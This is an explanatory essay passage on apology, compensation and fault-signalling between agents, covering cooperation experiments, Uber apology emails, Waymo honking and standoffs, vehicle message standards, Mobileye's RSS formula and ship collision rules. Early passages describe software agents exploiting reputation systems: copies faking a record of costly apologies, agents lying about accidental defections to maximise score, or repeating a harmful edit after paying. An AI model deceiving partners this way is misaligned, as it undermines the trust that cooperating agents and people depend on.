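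A fee can work without sentiment, but only if it matters to whoever controls the agent's behaviour. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021), which draws on the same line of research as Han and colleagues, stresses that the offending agent must bear the cost itself. If an agent pays from its owner's account and its instructions give no weight to the balance, the fee can restrain only the owner, and a wealthy owner may hardly notice it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tests language model agents with both free apologies and optional compensation, but whether an agent treats lost points as a real loss depends on how its designers built it.

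Free name changes are a bigger problem, because an agent can defect once, take 5 points and move on to another partner under a new name. It never apologises, so an apology fee doesn't affect it. A deposit made before the first round would affect it, if agents that left without repairing a defection lost their deposits. With the usual payoffs, a deposit above 5 points would turn each of these defections into a loss. Honest newcomers would have to deposit the same amount, but they would get it back.

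Copies of an agent can also fake a good record. If two copies with the same owner defect against each other and pay generous compensation, the money stays with the owner, but other agents see a history of costly apologies. They would need to know who owned both agents before relying on that history.

Finally, mistakes in the models are random, so an honest agent that pays will usually cooperate in the next round. But software often repeats a mistake until someone fixes it. If CyberBot II had been able to pay compensation, it could have paid after every deletion and then deleted the same text again. Its partner would have needed evidence that the fault had been fixed, as well as a payment.

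## What do words and payments repair between people?

Experiments with people can test these models, but people respond to tone, wording and signs of remorse as well as to what they stand to gain. Software agents may ignore those cues, so results that follow from the players' payoffs are more likely to hold for them than results that depend on whether an apology feels sincere.

### Claiming an accident in a noisy game

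In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players say what they had meant to do. Their 312 participants, at the University of Nottingham, played for money under the same rules as the first Harvard experiment, including its 1/8 error rate. About half of them also had to send a message with every move, stating which move they had chosen. The messages always arrived intact, but they were free to send and could be false. Each player saw the partner's message and actual move together, so a partner who sent "I chose to cooperate" alongside a defection was in effect claiming that the defection was an error.

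Messages helped only when cooperation was fairly valuable. These are the shares of moves that players meant as cooperation, by the ratio of benefit to cost:

| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no messages | 39% | 47% |
| First round, with messages | 28% | 60% |
| All rounds, no messages | 25% | 33% |
| All rounds, with messages | 21% | 44% |

Both increases at a ratio of 2 are statistically significant, while the decreases at 1.5 could be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues suggest that at a ratio of 2, cooperating is worthwhile if enough others do, and messages made people more willing to take that risk. At 1.5, simple strategies such as Grim cannot sustain cooperation, so a claim of good intentions is hard to believe. In the later Harvard experiment, the computer revealed players' true intentions, and cooperation rose even at a ratio of 1.5, where players' own messages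 had not raised it.

Nearly everyone lied at least once, but 78% of messages were true at a ratio of 2 and 68% at 1.5. Almost all the lies came from players who had defected but said they had cooperated. At both ratios, players admitted about 60% of their deliberate defections, but less than half of their first defections in a game. Admissions became more common as a game went on, mainly after the partner had openly defected. Players may have wanted the partner to recognise their defection as punishment rather than as unprovoked, a distinction that contrite strategies depend on.

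Because of the lies, only 24% of the defections that came with a cooperative message were real accidents at a ratio of 2, and only 8% at 1.5. The message was still informative. Given how often players at a ratio of 2 meant to cooperate, about 10% of all their defections would have been accidents, so a defection with a cooperative message was more than twice as likely to be an accident as defections overall.

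Receivers gave the claim some weight the first time. The next table shows how often they cooperated after a defection, depending on the partner's last two rounds:

| Partner's last two rounds | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and claimed an accident | 31% | 52% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 14% | 29% |
| Defected twice and claimed an accident both times | 7% | 16% |

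Software agents should also become suspicious the second time a player claims an accident. A player who always means to cooperate will have accidents in both of two given rounds only one time in 64, so a repeated excuse is much weaker evidence of good intent than a single one.

But the value of the first claim depended on people's reluctance to lie. At a ratio of 2, players who always defected and claimed to have cooperated earned 0.99 units a round, compared with 0.80 for those who always defected and admitted it. At 1.5 the figures were 0.39 and 0.26, and the liars earned more than any other group. Yet open defectors outnumbered consistent liars at both ratios, by about two to one at 1.5 and nearly four to one at 2. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying psychologically unpleasant, or that the open defectors hadn't learned that lying earned more. A program that searches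 for the highest score would have no reason to admit a deliberate defection. If all defectors lied, the chance that a claimed accident was real would fall from 24% back to about 10%.

The value of the relationship might restrain such a program. In simulations against the mix of strategies that people used, consistent liars could expect 1.09 units a round at a ratio of 2, and cooperative strategies 1.10 to 1.14. At a ratio of 1.5, liars could expect 0.49 and cooperative strategies less than 0.20.

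### Penance after a betrayal

The Nottingham players could claim an accident but could not offer to make up for it. Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) studied such offers in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, with 225 students at Washington University in St. Louis. They read a tutorial on the benefits of cooperation and then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with what they believed was another student. Each player earned 3.6 points if both cooperated and 0.03 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 points and the cooperator earned nothing. Points increased a participant's chance of winning $10.

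The partner was really a program. It encouraged cooperation for 5 or 15 rounds, then defected for several rounds in a row. After the first defections, it either blamed the experimenter for taking the wrong card or admitted that it had been trying to do better for itself. Later it apologized and suggested going back to cooperating.

Some participants received only these words. Others also received an offer of penance, in which the program would cooperate for one or two rounds while the participant defected. Another group could name its own terms. The researchers then announced that five rounds remained and counted how often participants cooperated in those rounds. In a game with a known last round, standard theory predicts that rational players will always defect.

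| Offer that came with the apology | Cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Cooperated in the final round | Never cooperated in the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2.16 | 24% | 40% |
| One round of penance | 3.50 | 36% | 11% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.32 | 47% | 15% |
| "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" | 1.9 | 28% | 44% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 3.85 | 53% | 0% |

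Many participants cooperated after words alone, but every participant received an apology, so the experiment can't show how many would have cooperated without one. It gives stronger evidence on how penance compares with words. One round of penance raised cooperation by more than half compared with words alone, and a second round made no significant difference.

The payoffs don't explain why so small an offer worked. The average participant had lost about 21 points to the program's defections, and two rounds of penance returned only 8. The offer also gave up too little to distinguish an honest partner from an exploiter. Each round of penance meant forgoing only the 0.03 points the program earned per round once both sides were defecting, and an exploiter would readily give that up for another chance to take 4. Bottom and colleagues conclude that the symbolism of the penance may matter more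 than its size. An agent that judges an offer by how much the other side gives up would have learned little from this one, except that the program could keep a promise.

The effect of wording is even harder to explain by incentives. When the program asked "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", 26 of 43 participants named no penance, and the group cooperated no more than people who had received only words. The researchers suspected that the question shifted the burden to the victim, so they recruited 40 more students and had the program ask "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" All of them cooperated at least once in the last five rounds. They requested an average of 1.45 rounds of penance, much less than they needed to cover their losses. The gap between the groups is large, though the wording may not account for all of it because the second group took part later. An agent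 that responded only to the terms of an offer would respond to both questions in the same way.

Excuses and confessions worked about equally well overall. Among participants who received an open offer, a confession worked better after a short relationship, with 3.60 cooperative choices compared with 2.32 after an excuse. After a long relationship, the excuse seemed to work better, by 3.20 to 2.48, but the difference was not statistically significant. A software agent using Bayes' rule would show a similar pattern, because an accident is a more plausible explanation when the partner has a longer record of cooperation. But an excuse that people disbelieve can backfire. Among participants who ignored the open offer, those given an excuse cooperated in an average of 0.73 of the last five rounds, compared with 2.09 for those given a confession. Several of those given an excuse wrote back sarcastically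 about the experimenter's wrong card.

### Sincerity and forgiveness

Penance benefits the victim, so victims may respond well to it only because they are better off. Ohtsubo and Watanabe ran three experiments to test whether the cost of an apology matters in itself. In the first, participants imagined that someone had wronged them and then apologised, with or without a gift. In the second, the apology cost the offender something without giving the victim anything. For example, the offender cancelled a shift at a part-time job to apologise sooner.

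The third experiment used real money. Participants learned that a partner, who was fictitious, had split 1,000 yen with them and kept 800. The partner then sent an apology, either for free or by paying a fee that did not go to the participant. In all three experiments, people judged the costly apology to be more sincere. In the third, they also held back from sending the partner a complaint.

Since the game was over by then, participants had nothing to gain from working out whether the partner was sincere. Ohtsubo and Watanabe left out further rounds to rule out the possibility that participants were calculating their future earnings. They believe people have an evolved sensitivity to the cost of an apology, which operates even when the relationship has no future. A software agent would have no such sensitivity unless its designers or its training gave it one.

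Judging an apology sincere is also different from forgiving the offender. Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) measured both with 790 employed people in Japan, aged 20 to 40, who read four stories about friends who caused them trouble. In one, a friend's stream of text messages gets the reader scolded by a boss. The friend then either travels for more than two hours that night to apologise or apologises the next time they meet. The stories also varied in whether the friend had known that the reader was at work. These are the correlations between the cost of the apology and the readers' responses, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

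| What the story said about intention | Perceived sincerity | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The friend didn't know of the harm | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Unclear | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| The friend knew and went ahead | 0.43 | 0.27 |

In every version, an apology's cost affected how sincere it seemed more than it affected forgiveness. A preliminary study by Ohtsubo and Watanabe had suggested that cost makes no difference to forgiveness when the harm was clearly unintended, but Ohtsubo and Higuchi did not replicate this. The earlier study may have missed a small effect, or its participants may have forgiven accidents so readily that a costly apology could add little. These results are reports of how people think they would feel, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than choices with money at stake.

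Ohtsubo and Watanabe give a strategic reason why sincerity and forgiveness don't always go together. Whether forgiving makes sense depends on how likely the offender is to cooperate, how much the victim would gain from a good relationship, and how much they would lose from another betrayal. If the gain is large and the possible loss is small, forgiving can make sense even when the apology is unconvincing. This reasoning applies equally to software, and it may partly explain why results for free apologies differ between experiments. Ohtsubo and Watanabe point out that Bottom and colleagues found a small benefit, whereas Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) found very little.

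### Ho's model of apology

The economist Benjamin Ho developed a more general theory in *Apologies as Signals* (2012). *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) applies it to customers and firms. A customer can't tell whether a late delivery means the firm is unreliable or just unlucky. A costly apology can help the customer decide, because an unreliable firm would eventually lose the customer anyway and so has less reason to pay for one. The firm apologises if the apology costs less than its profit from the customer multiplied by the increase in the chance that the customer stays.

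The model predicts that apologies work better when they cost more and when they come early in a relationship, before the customer has made up their mind. An apology can also work as a promise. The customer stays with a firm that apologises but leaves if it fails again, so only a firm that expects to do better will apologise.

Ho tested the theory with a trust game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who can choose whether to return some of it. Ohtsubo and Watanabe, citing the results before they were published, report that free apologies had a positive effect but that making apologies more costly made no significant difference. In Ho's theory, a free apology can be honest if deceptive apologies bring some later punishment. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that offenders would believe the threat of punishment, since a victim who threatens to punish the next offence has just declined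 to punish this one.

### Apologies for late Uber rides

Halperin and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 1.5 million Uber riders in 2017. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. They had already estimated that riders spent 5% to 10% less after a very late trip than similar riders whose trips had been on time.

The experiment covered the most delayed 5% of trips in six large US markets, which usually arrived at least 10 to 15 minutes after the estimated time. An hour after such a trip, riders received one of seven emails or, in the control group, none. A basic apology said that the trip had taken longer than estimated. In another version, Uber accepted fault for the bad estimate, and in a third it said that it was working hard to provide reliable arrival times. Each apology came either alone or with a $5 coupon for a future trip, and the seventh email contained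 a coupon without an apology.

The table shows the estimated change in later spending compared with the control group. The figures leave out any amount that coupons paid for:

| Email | After 7 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Apology accepting fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Apology with a commitment | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
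| Apology accepting fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Apology with a commitment and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

None of the three apologies had a statistically significant effect on its own after seven days. By day 84, their combined effect was significantly negative. Coupons raised first-week spending by more than they cost, except perhaps alongside the commitment, but they recovered only a fraction of the 5% to 10% loss. Adding an apology to the coupon made no clear difference. Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, so the effect on those who read the apologies may have been stronger than these averages suggest.

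The coupon showed that Uber was willing to pay, but it also made the next trip cheaper and was worth nothing to a rider who left. A discount on future dealings could likewise give an injured software agent a reason to return, whether or not the agent took it as a sign of good intentions.

Halperin and colleagues compared their coupon with $5 coupons that Uber had sent at random times, to separate the effect of the apology from that of the discount. They estimated that the random coupons did 8.3% worse for spending net of discounts. The comparison is flawed because riders could use the random coupon repeatedly within a week, and each use lowered net spending. An experiment at Via, a competing ride company, is more persuasive. A $5 coupon after a late pickup increased net spending there, while neither a coupon at a random time nor an apology without a coupon had a significant effect. Via's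 researchers found no effect for late arrivals.

In a 2010 experiment on an auction website, Johannes Abeler and colleagues found that a free apology persuaded more customers to change a bad rating than an offer of payment did. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers may have seen the payment as a bribe, since the seller offered it in return for a better rating. A customer also loses very little by changing a rating, whereas staying with an unreliable partner can lead to further losses.

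Apologies to Uber riders were least effective after moderately late trips and more effective after slightly or extremely late ones. The researchers argue that a moderate delay is the clearest sign of a bad firm, because extreme delays usually come from weather or traffic. This is plausible but doesn't follow from their model, which assumes that good and bad firms' delays follow bell curves of equal width around different averages. Under that assumption, a longer delay is always stronger evidence against the firm. An injured agent should treat extreme harm as a likely accident only if it knows of rare outside causes that affect good and bad partners alike.

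The evidence was mixed for the prediction that apologies work best early in a relationship. Apologies with coupons appeared to help most among riders who had taken ten trips or fewer, but apologies alone appeared to help those riders least. All these estimates were imprecise.

Repeated apologies can backfire. Some riders who had a second or third late trip received another apology, while others did not. A second apology made no significant difference, even with a coupon. Riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent significantly less over the next week than riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. They also took fewer trips, so the discount itself doesn't explain the fall in spending.

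Halperin and colleagues think that riders heard each apology as a promise of better service and judged Uber more harshly when it failed again. An agent that keeps records could reach the same judgment without the annoyance that may explain some of the riders' reaction. If another agent reports that it has fixed a fault and the fault returns, either the report was false or the repair failed, and its next report deserves less trust either way.

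## How do drivers and self-driving cars signal fault and calm friction?

Drivers who get in each other's way seldom have a record to judge each other by, and they will probably never meet again, so they lack the future dealings that support cooperation in repeated games. They have a few seconds to communicate, using only lights, a horn, gestures and the way they drive. The writer David Louis Edelman recalls nearly sideswiping a church van in his blind spot. The people in the van could honk, yell and shake their fists, but in the two seconds before they parted he couldn't think of any way to admit his mistake.

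### Why small mistakes make drivers so angry

Parkinson (2001), in *Anger On and Off the Road*, asked 113 people to describe two recent times they had been angry, one while driving and one in another setting. On the road, they blamed the other person more exclusively, and communication difficulties more often caused the anger. The targets of their anger also took longer to notice it. Bad moods don't seem to explain the difference, since people had felt less negative before the driving incidents than before the others.

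Soro, Wollstädter and Rakotonirainy, in *Advanced In-Vehicle Applications to Mitigate Driver Aggression*, point out that face-to-face anger usually cools once the offender acknowledges it. Cars block that acknowledgement. In a 2011 survey they cite, half of drivers admitted to having verbally abused another driver, and 82% of those felt it was justified.

*Anger-provoking events in driving diaries* (Wickens, Roseborough and colleagues, 2013) found that offended drivers most often attributed the other driver's behaviour to negligence. Many of them would therefore learn more from a signal that means "I saw what I did" than from one that means "I didn't intend that", which they already assume.

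A horn can't convey either message, and the driver who hears it may not know whether it is a warning or a complaint. Honking is also a poor measure of how bad the offence was. The Association for Psychological Science's *Higher Status People Are Meaner Drivers* describes a 1968 experiment by Anthony Doob and Alan Gross in which people stuck behind an old car honked sooner than people stuck behind an expensive one. *People are more likely to honk at bad drivers* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an online experiment with simulated dashcam videos, in which participants were more inclined to honk at a bad driver whose bumper sticker supported the opposing political party.

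### Attempts to give drivers a way to say sorry

Drivers have informal signals of courtesy. In a survey for LSE's *The ripple effect of driving behaviour*, 88% of respondents said there were unwritten rules about how to behave towards other drivers. For example, a driver who lets another merge expects a gesture of thanks. But the gestures are not standard. The NZ Herald reports a survey in which nearly a third of people were unsure how to thank others on the road.

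The same signal can also mean different things in different countries. Many drivers in Japan blink their hazard lights to say thank you, whereas the British Highway Code reserves hazard lights for warning others of an obstruction or danger. A driver who apologises with a local signal may therefore alarm or confuse a visitor.

Several organisations have tried to introduce a clear apology signal. In the late 1980s the National Motorists Association, an American lobby group, included "sorry" in a set of seven hand gestures, according to Willamette Week's *Isn't There Some Kind of "I'm Sorry" Signal* (2019). In 1990 a Belgian insurer gave its members a red plastic hand for "I'm sorry" and a green one for "go ahead", but motorists found them hard to use and the campaign ended. NIH's *Innovative approaches anger management* (2002) describes a planned rear-window device that would display "Please",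 "Thank you" or "I am sorry" at the press of a button. The project also meant to check whether people could remember a courtesy code for hazard lights. Memory is a real obstacle because a signal only works if other drivers know what it means.

Wang, Terken and Hu (2017), in *CarNote*, who also tell the story of the Belgian hands, tested an explanation instead of an apology. Thirty people drove a simulated motorway on which three cars sped and overtook, and three others crawled along in the middle lane. Half the participants had a screen that labelled most of these cars with a reason, such as "in a hurry to the hospital" or "searching the way". The others saw the same map without the labels. Afterwards the participants rated their reactions on scales from 1 to 5:

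| | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with fast drivers | 3.02 | 2.45 |
| Empathy with slow drivers | 2.83 | 2.33 |
| Forgiveness of fast drivers | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| Forgiveness of slow drivers | 2.96 | 2.29 |
| Anger at fast drivers | 3.07 | 2.93 |
| Anger at slow drivers | 3.19 | 2.96 |

The differences in empathy and forgiveness are statistically significant. The abstract reports that anger fell too, but the differences in anger ratings are not significant and are slightly in the opposite direction. The study measured feelings in a simulator and did not measure whether anyone honked less or drove less aggressively.

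All the labels in the experiment were supposed to be true. On a real road, anyone in a hurry could claim to be on the way to hospital, so Wang and colleagues propose limiting each driver to two hours of labels a month. Somebody who drives 30 hours a month could then make false claims for at most a fifteenth of that time. The limit restricts how long drivers can lie but doesn't reveal which labels are false, because true and false labels count towards it equally.

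### The Waymo cars that honked at each other

In 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis began honking at each other in a San Francisco car park. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, had rented the car park at 2nd and Harrison streets so its cars could wait and recharge between rides. The honking began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. In ABC30's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024), one neighbour said it first woke him at about 4 a.m. Xataka On reports that the noise lasted up to an hour and that another neighbour streamed it live.

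*Honking in parking lots at night*, from heise online, explains that a safety feature Waymo had recently added made its cars sound their horns when another vehicle reversed towards them. This set off chain reactions in the car park.

The rule makes sense on a street, where a person backing up may not have noticed the car behind. In the car park, the vehicle backing up was usually another Waymo. Its sensors had presumably already detected the cars around it, so the horn gave it no useful information. Dozens of cars were also manoeuvring in a small space, so ordinary parking kept triggering the horn.

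The cars were reacting to each other's movements, not to each other's horns, so this was not a retaliation spiral. But like the Wikipedia bots in their disputes, each car followed a sensible rule, and the trouble came from putting many cars with the same rule in one place.

Residents still heard Waymo cars honking after at least two software updates, and TechCrunch's *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved for real this time* reports that Waymo fixed the problem, found that it had returned and fixed it again. Waymo had a large advantage because it controlled every car involved and could change the behaviour of both sides with a single update.

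### Standoffs between driverless cars

Common ownership doesn't prevent every conflict. On 6 December 2025, three empty Waymo cars blocked a steep street in San Francisco's North Beach, at the corner of Kearny and Vallejo. One was facing uphill and another was partway through a turn when the two touched. A third, heading downhill, could not get past. InsideEVs' *Causing "Waymo" Problems Than Necessary!* notes that none of them honked, signalled or backed up. A resident who was trying to leave his garage called it a "Waymo standoff", and a video of it drew more than three million views.

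A worker in a yellow vest eventually arrived. James Conrad, who wrote about the incident for a local website, says the worker had the turning car back out, which cleared the way for the other two. Waymo said the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a turn on a dead-end street. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the company's roadside team then drove the two cars back to the depot manually. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes a statement in which Waymo promised to learn from the incident but didn't say which car had made the mistake.

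Coordination is harder between cars from different companies. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) drew attention to a video of a three-way standoff in Austin, Texas, between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), says the cars met on a narrow street with parked vehicles on both sides. According to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room. The Cybercab went back and forth several times without breaking the deadlock. The cars had no shared channel for agreeing on who should go first.

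The Cybercab's movements show that a car's motion can be an ambiguous signal. A car that reverses a little and then moves forward again might be giving way, changing its plan or making room for its own next manoeuvre. If it is giving way, the other car has to recognise that in time to go.

Fault was much clearer in another Austin standoff about a week later. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) reports a passenger's account of a Waymo that turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his Cybercab. A second Waymo had pulled up behind the Cybercab, so it could not back away, and the Waymo that had caused the standoff needed to move.

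A fixed convention can settle such encounters without any discussion of fault. Starship told GB News, in *Co-op delivery robot has hilarious 'standoff' on streets*, that when two of its delivery robots meet at a road crossing, the one on the traffic island reverses or moves aside so that the other can finish crossing. The rule works because it gives the robots different roles. If both were simply told to "give way", each would wait for the other. Robots with the same owner still need such a rule. Futurism describes two robots, apparently both owned by another company, Serve Robotics, that stopped face to face beside an emergency crew in Hollywood.

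Fleets could agree on conventions more easily than human drivers can, because they meet repeatedly. The Chinese report puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars, and Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October 2026. Cars running the two companies' software meet every day, even though any two individual cars may meet only once. Each company can log how the other's cars behave, and stands to gain from an arrangement that lets both fleets through.

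### Displays that other road users can read

Most people a driverless car meets are not in another driverless car, and it has no driver to wave at them. Engineers have therefore proposed external displays, lights or screens that show what the car is about to do. People may take advantage of cars that always avoid conflict. A Waymo manager told The Wall Street Journal that cars become disruptive when they are too passive (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025).

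In *Please, Go Ahead! Fostering Prosocial Driving with Sympathy-Eliciting Automated Vehicle External Displays*, Sahin Ippoliti, Trilck and colleagues designed displays that imitate informal courtesy cues, hoping that sympathetic drivers would let the car go. They tested the idea with video clips and an online survey of 90 people. Participants treated automated cars without a display no differently from cars with human drivers, which gives some reason to doubt the concern that drivers would treat the two differently. People may still act differently on the road than in a survey, for example when they are late for work.

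*Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compared two ways to show human drivers instructions to go or yield when they met automated cars at intersections. The instructions appeared either on the outside of the automated car or on a screen inside the participant's own car. Participants trusted the automated cars more with either display than in a control condition, in which they knew the cars would not communicate with them. They also tended to drive more slowly in the control condition.

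Participants noticed the screen in their own car sooner and seemed to respond faster. They also knew that its message was for them, whereas a message on the outside of a car could have been for anyone nearby. Similarly, if a car displays an apology on its exterior after several drivers have braked, each may wonder whom it is for, and a driver who saw no offence may think there has been one.

People can also misread a display that nobody has explained to them. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, found that an external display improved pedestrians' decisions and their understanding of a car's intentions. They argue that pedestrians need to know how the display works before they can rely on it. The courtesy code for hazard lights had the same problem.

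These experiments cover only messages about what a car is about to do, but messages about what it has just done wrong might also be useful. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* analysed 117 TikTok videos and more than 2,000 comments on them, and concluded that robots need ways to negotiate a path with several people, explain unexpected behaviour and ask for help when they can't cope.

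So far, companies have mostly apologised on their robots' behalf. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot smashed the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. The company later put an advertisement on the repaired shelter with a picture of the robot and the words "Nasir is sorry", as CBS News' *Delivery robot apologizes for breaking CTA bus shelter* reports. The advertisement also promised that the robot would do better.

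A separate statement from Serve was more informative. The company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the glass at the same time, and that it had since improved how the robots interpret glass, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. Others can check the claimed improvement by watching whether the robots keep hitting shelters. A resident who had started a petition to pause the city's robot trial was not placated. He said he was thankful nobody had been hurt, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

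Compensation can also fail to help the victim. 404 Media's *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian, company offered promo codes to apologize* reports that after a Starship robot knocked over an employee at Arizona State University, the company offered her its insurance information and promo codes for the delivery service. Like Uber's coupons, the codes are useful only to a victim who wants to use the service again.

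### What vehicles can tell each other

Messages sent directly between vehicles avoid some of the problems with displays, because software on both sides can use the same definitions. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts such messages into four classes in its standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (current edition 2025).

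| Class | What a message conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status sharing | The present situation | A car's position, or a pedestrian approaching a crossing |
| Intent sharing | What the sender plans to do | A car's planned path |
| Agreement seeking | A plan that includes other vehicles | A proposal for a coordinated merge |
| Prescriptive | An instruction to other vehicles | Roadside equipment directs cars through a merge |

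Connected Automated Driving's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* summarises an intent message as "What I plan to do" and an agreement-seeking message as "What I want you to do". In the three-way Austin standoff, the Cybercab could have sent the Waymo an intent message saying that it was reversing to make room, or sent an agreement-seeking message proposing an order in which all three cars would move. A prescriptive system could have imposed an order, but only if the street had the necessary equipment.

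SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) sets out a message format that vehicles can use to share and coordinate manoeuvres. It helps only if competing companies install it and act on each other's messages.

False messages are a smaller danger here than in many other settings. If a car announces that it will reverse, the other car's sensors can detect within seconds whether it does. A claim that explains a demand, such as "I can't reverse because something is behind me", is harder to check when the obstacle is out of the other car's view.

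J3216's four classes let a car report where it is, what it plans and what it is asking others to do, but none covers past conduct, such as having caused a conflict. The car can still do most of what is needed to put things right. For example, a car that has turned into the wrong lane can announce that it will back out and then do it, which gives the other car what it needs whether or not anyone admits fault.

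### A formula for blame

To admit fault, a car would first have to work out that it was at fault. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems then owned by Intel, proposed a way to calculate this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The model is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns five rules of careful driving into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
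2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if it is possible to do so without causing another.

For a car that follows another, the model calculates the smallest safe gap. Let *v* be the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. Suppose the car behind needs a response time *r*, during which it might still accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front may brake as hard as *m*. The safe gap is

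*vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*m*),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance that the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h. With a response time of 1 second, *a* at 2 m/s², *b* at 4 and *m* at 8, the gap must be at least 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

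RSS defines a similar safe distance to the side. A situation becomes dangerous when both distances are too small at once, and each car must then make a "proper response". In the example, the car behind must not accelerate faster than *a* during its response time and must then brake at *b* or harder. The car in front must not brake harder than *m*. An agent is responsible for an accident if it didn't make the proper response. If every agent always makes the proper response, no accidents happen in the model.

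This resembles the idea of standing in contrite tit for tat, because a shared rule determines who did wrong and no one has to guess at intentions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of social norms that allow assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving. The fifth rule also requires restraint from drivers who have done nothing wrong. If another car cuts in dangerously, the driver behind must brake when that would prevent a crash, and may not punish the offender.

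The calculation can fail. Suppose a yellow car can't see a blue car, a red car fails to respond properly to the blue car, and the yellow and blue cars collide. The yellow car was entitled to assume that the red car was driving properly, and the red car wasn't in the collision, so responsibility is unclear, according to the Mobileye paper. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds that information reaches cars with a delay. Two cars can therefore calculate different start times for the danger, just as two contrite players can hold different records of who is in bad standing.

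The five rules are also informal. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that nobody can strictly prove that a manoeuvre satisfies them, but arguments that it does can help explain a car's behaviour to the public and decide who is liable.

RSS is less useful for minor conflicts because it assigns responsibility only for accidents. Cars that stand still in a narrow street are responding properly under RSS, however long they block it. The Waymo that turned into the wrong lane in Austin hit nobody, so there was no accident for it to be responsible for. A car that has broken the rules also has nothing to make up for at its next encounter, whereas a contrite player would accept a loss before cooperation resumed.

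A car could in principle use RSS to check its own log for a failure to make the proper response, and report any failure to the other vehicle. Its owner might object, because the report could decide who pays for the damage. A commitment to give way carries less legal risk. Competing fleets could agree, for instance, that a car in the wrong lane always backs out first if the road behind it is clear. The other car could then predict this move, which would also serve as amends for the error.

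## How do ships signal intention, doubt and restraint?

Ships usually have minutes to deal with a conflict, but they turn slowly and stop even more slowly, so a late correction may not help. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) therefore set in advance which of two ships on a collision course must give way. If both ships follow the rules, neither harms the other and no apology is needed.

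### One crossing encounter

*A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated crossing between an autonomous ship and a crewed one. The autonomous ship is heading north-north-east at 18 knots. The crewed ship is about three nautical miles off its port (left) bow, heading roughly east at 12 knots. If neither turns, the autonomous ship will pass about three quarters of a mile ahead of the crewed ship in a little over nine minutes. The paper treats any passing distance under a mile as too close in open sea.

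When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. Here that is the crewed ship. It should act early, turn or slow down enough for the other ship to notice, and avoid crossing ahead if it can. The usual solution is to turn to starboard and pass behind. The autonomous ship is the "stand-on" vessel, and its duties under Rule 17 change as the ships get closer:

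1. At first it must keep its course and speed, so that the crewed ship can plan around it.
2. Once it is clear that the crewed ship is not taking proper action, the autonomous ship may manoeuvre.
3. Once the crewed ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself, the autonomous ship must do whatever will best help to avoid one.

The rules set no distances for the second and third stages, so officers have to judge when each begins. A stand-on ship that acts in the second stage should avoid turning to port if it can, because the other ship may be making a late turn to starboard, into the same water.

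Like a driver under Mobileye's rules for cars, the wronged ship must not retaliate, and may eventually have to manoeuvre to avoid a collision that the other ship should have prevented. This gives a lazy crew that should give way a reason to wait for the other ship to move. The main deterrents are the danger of waiting and the blame for an accident, since the give-way ship keeps its duty throughout.

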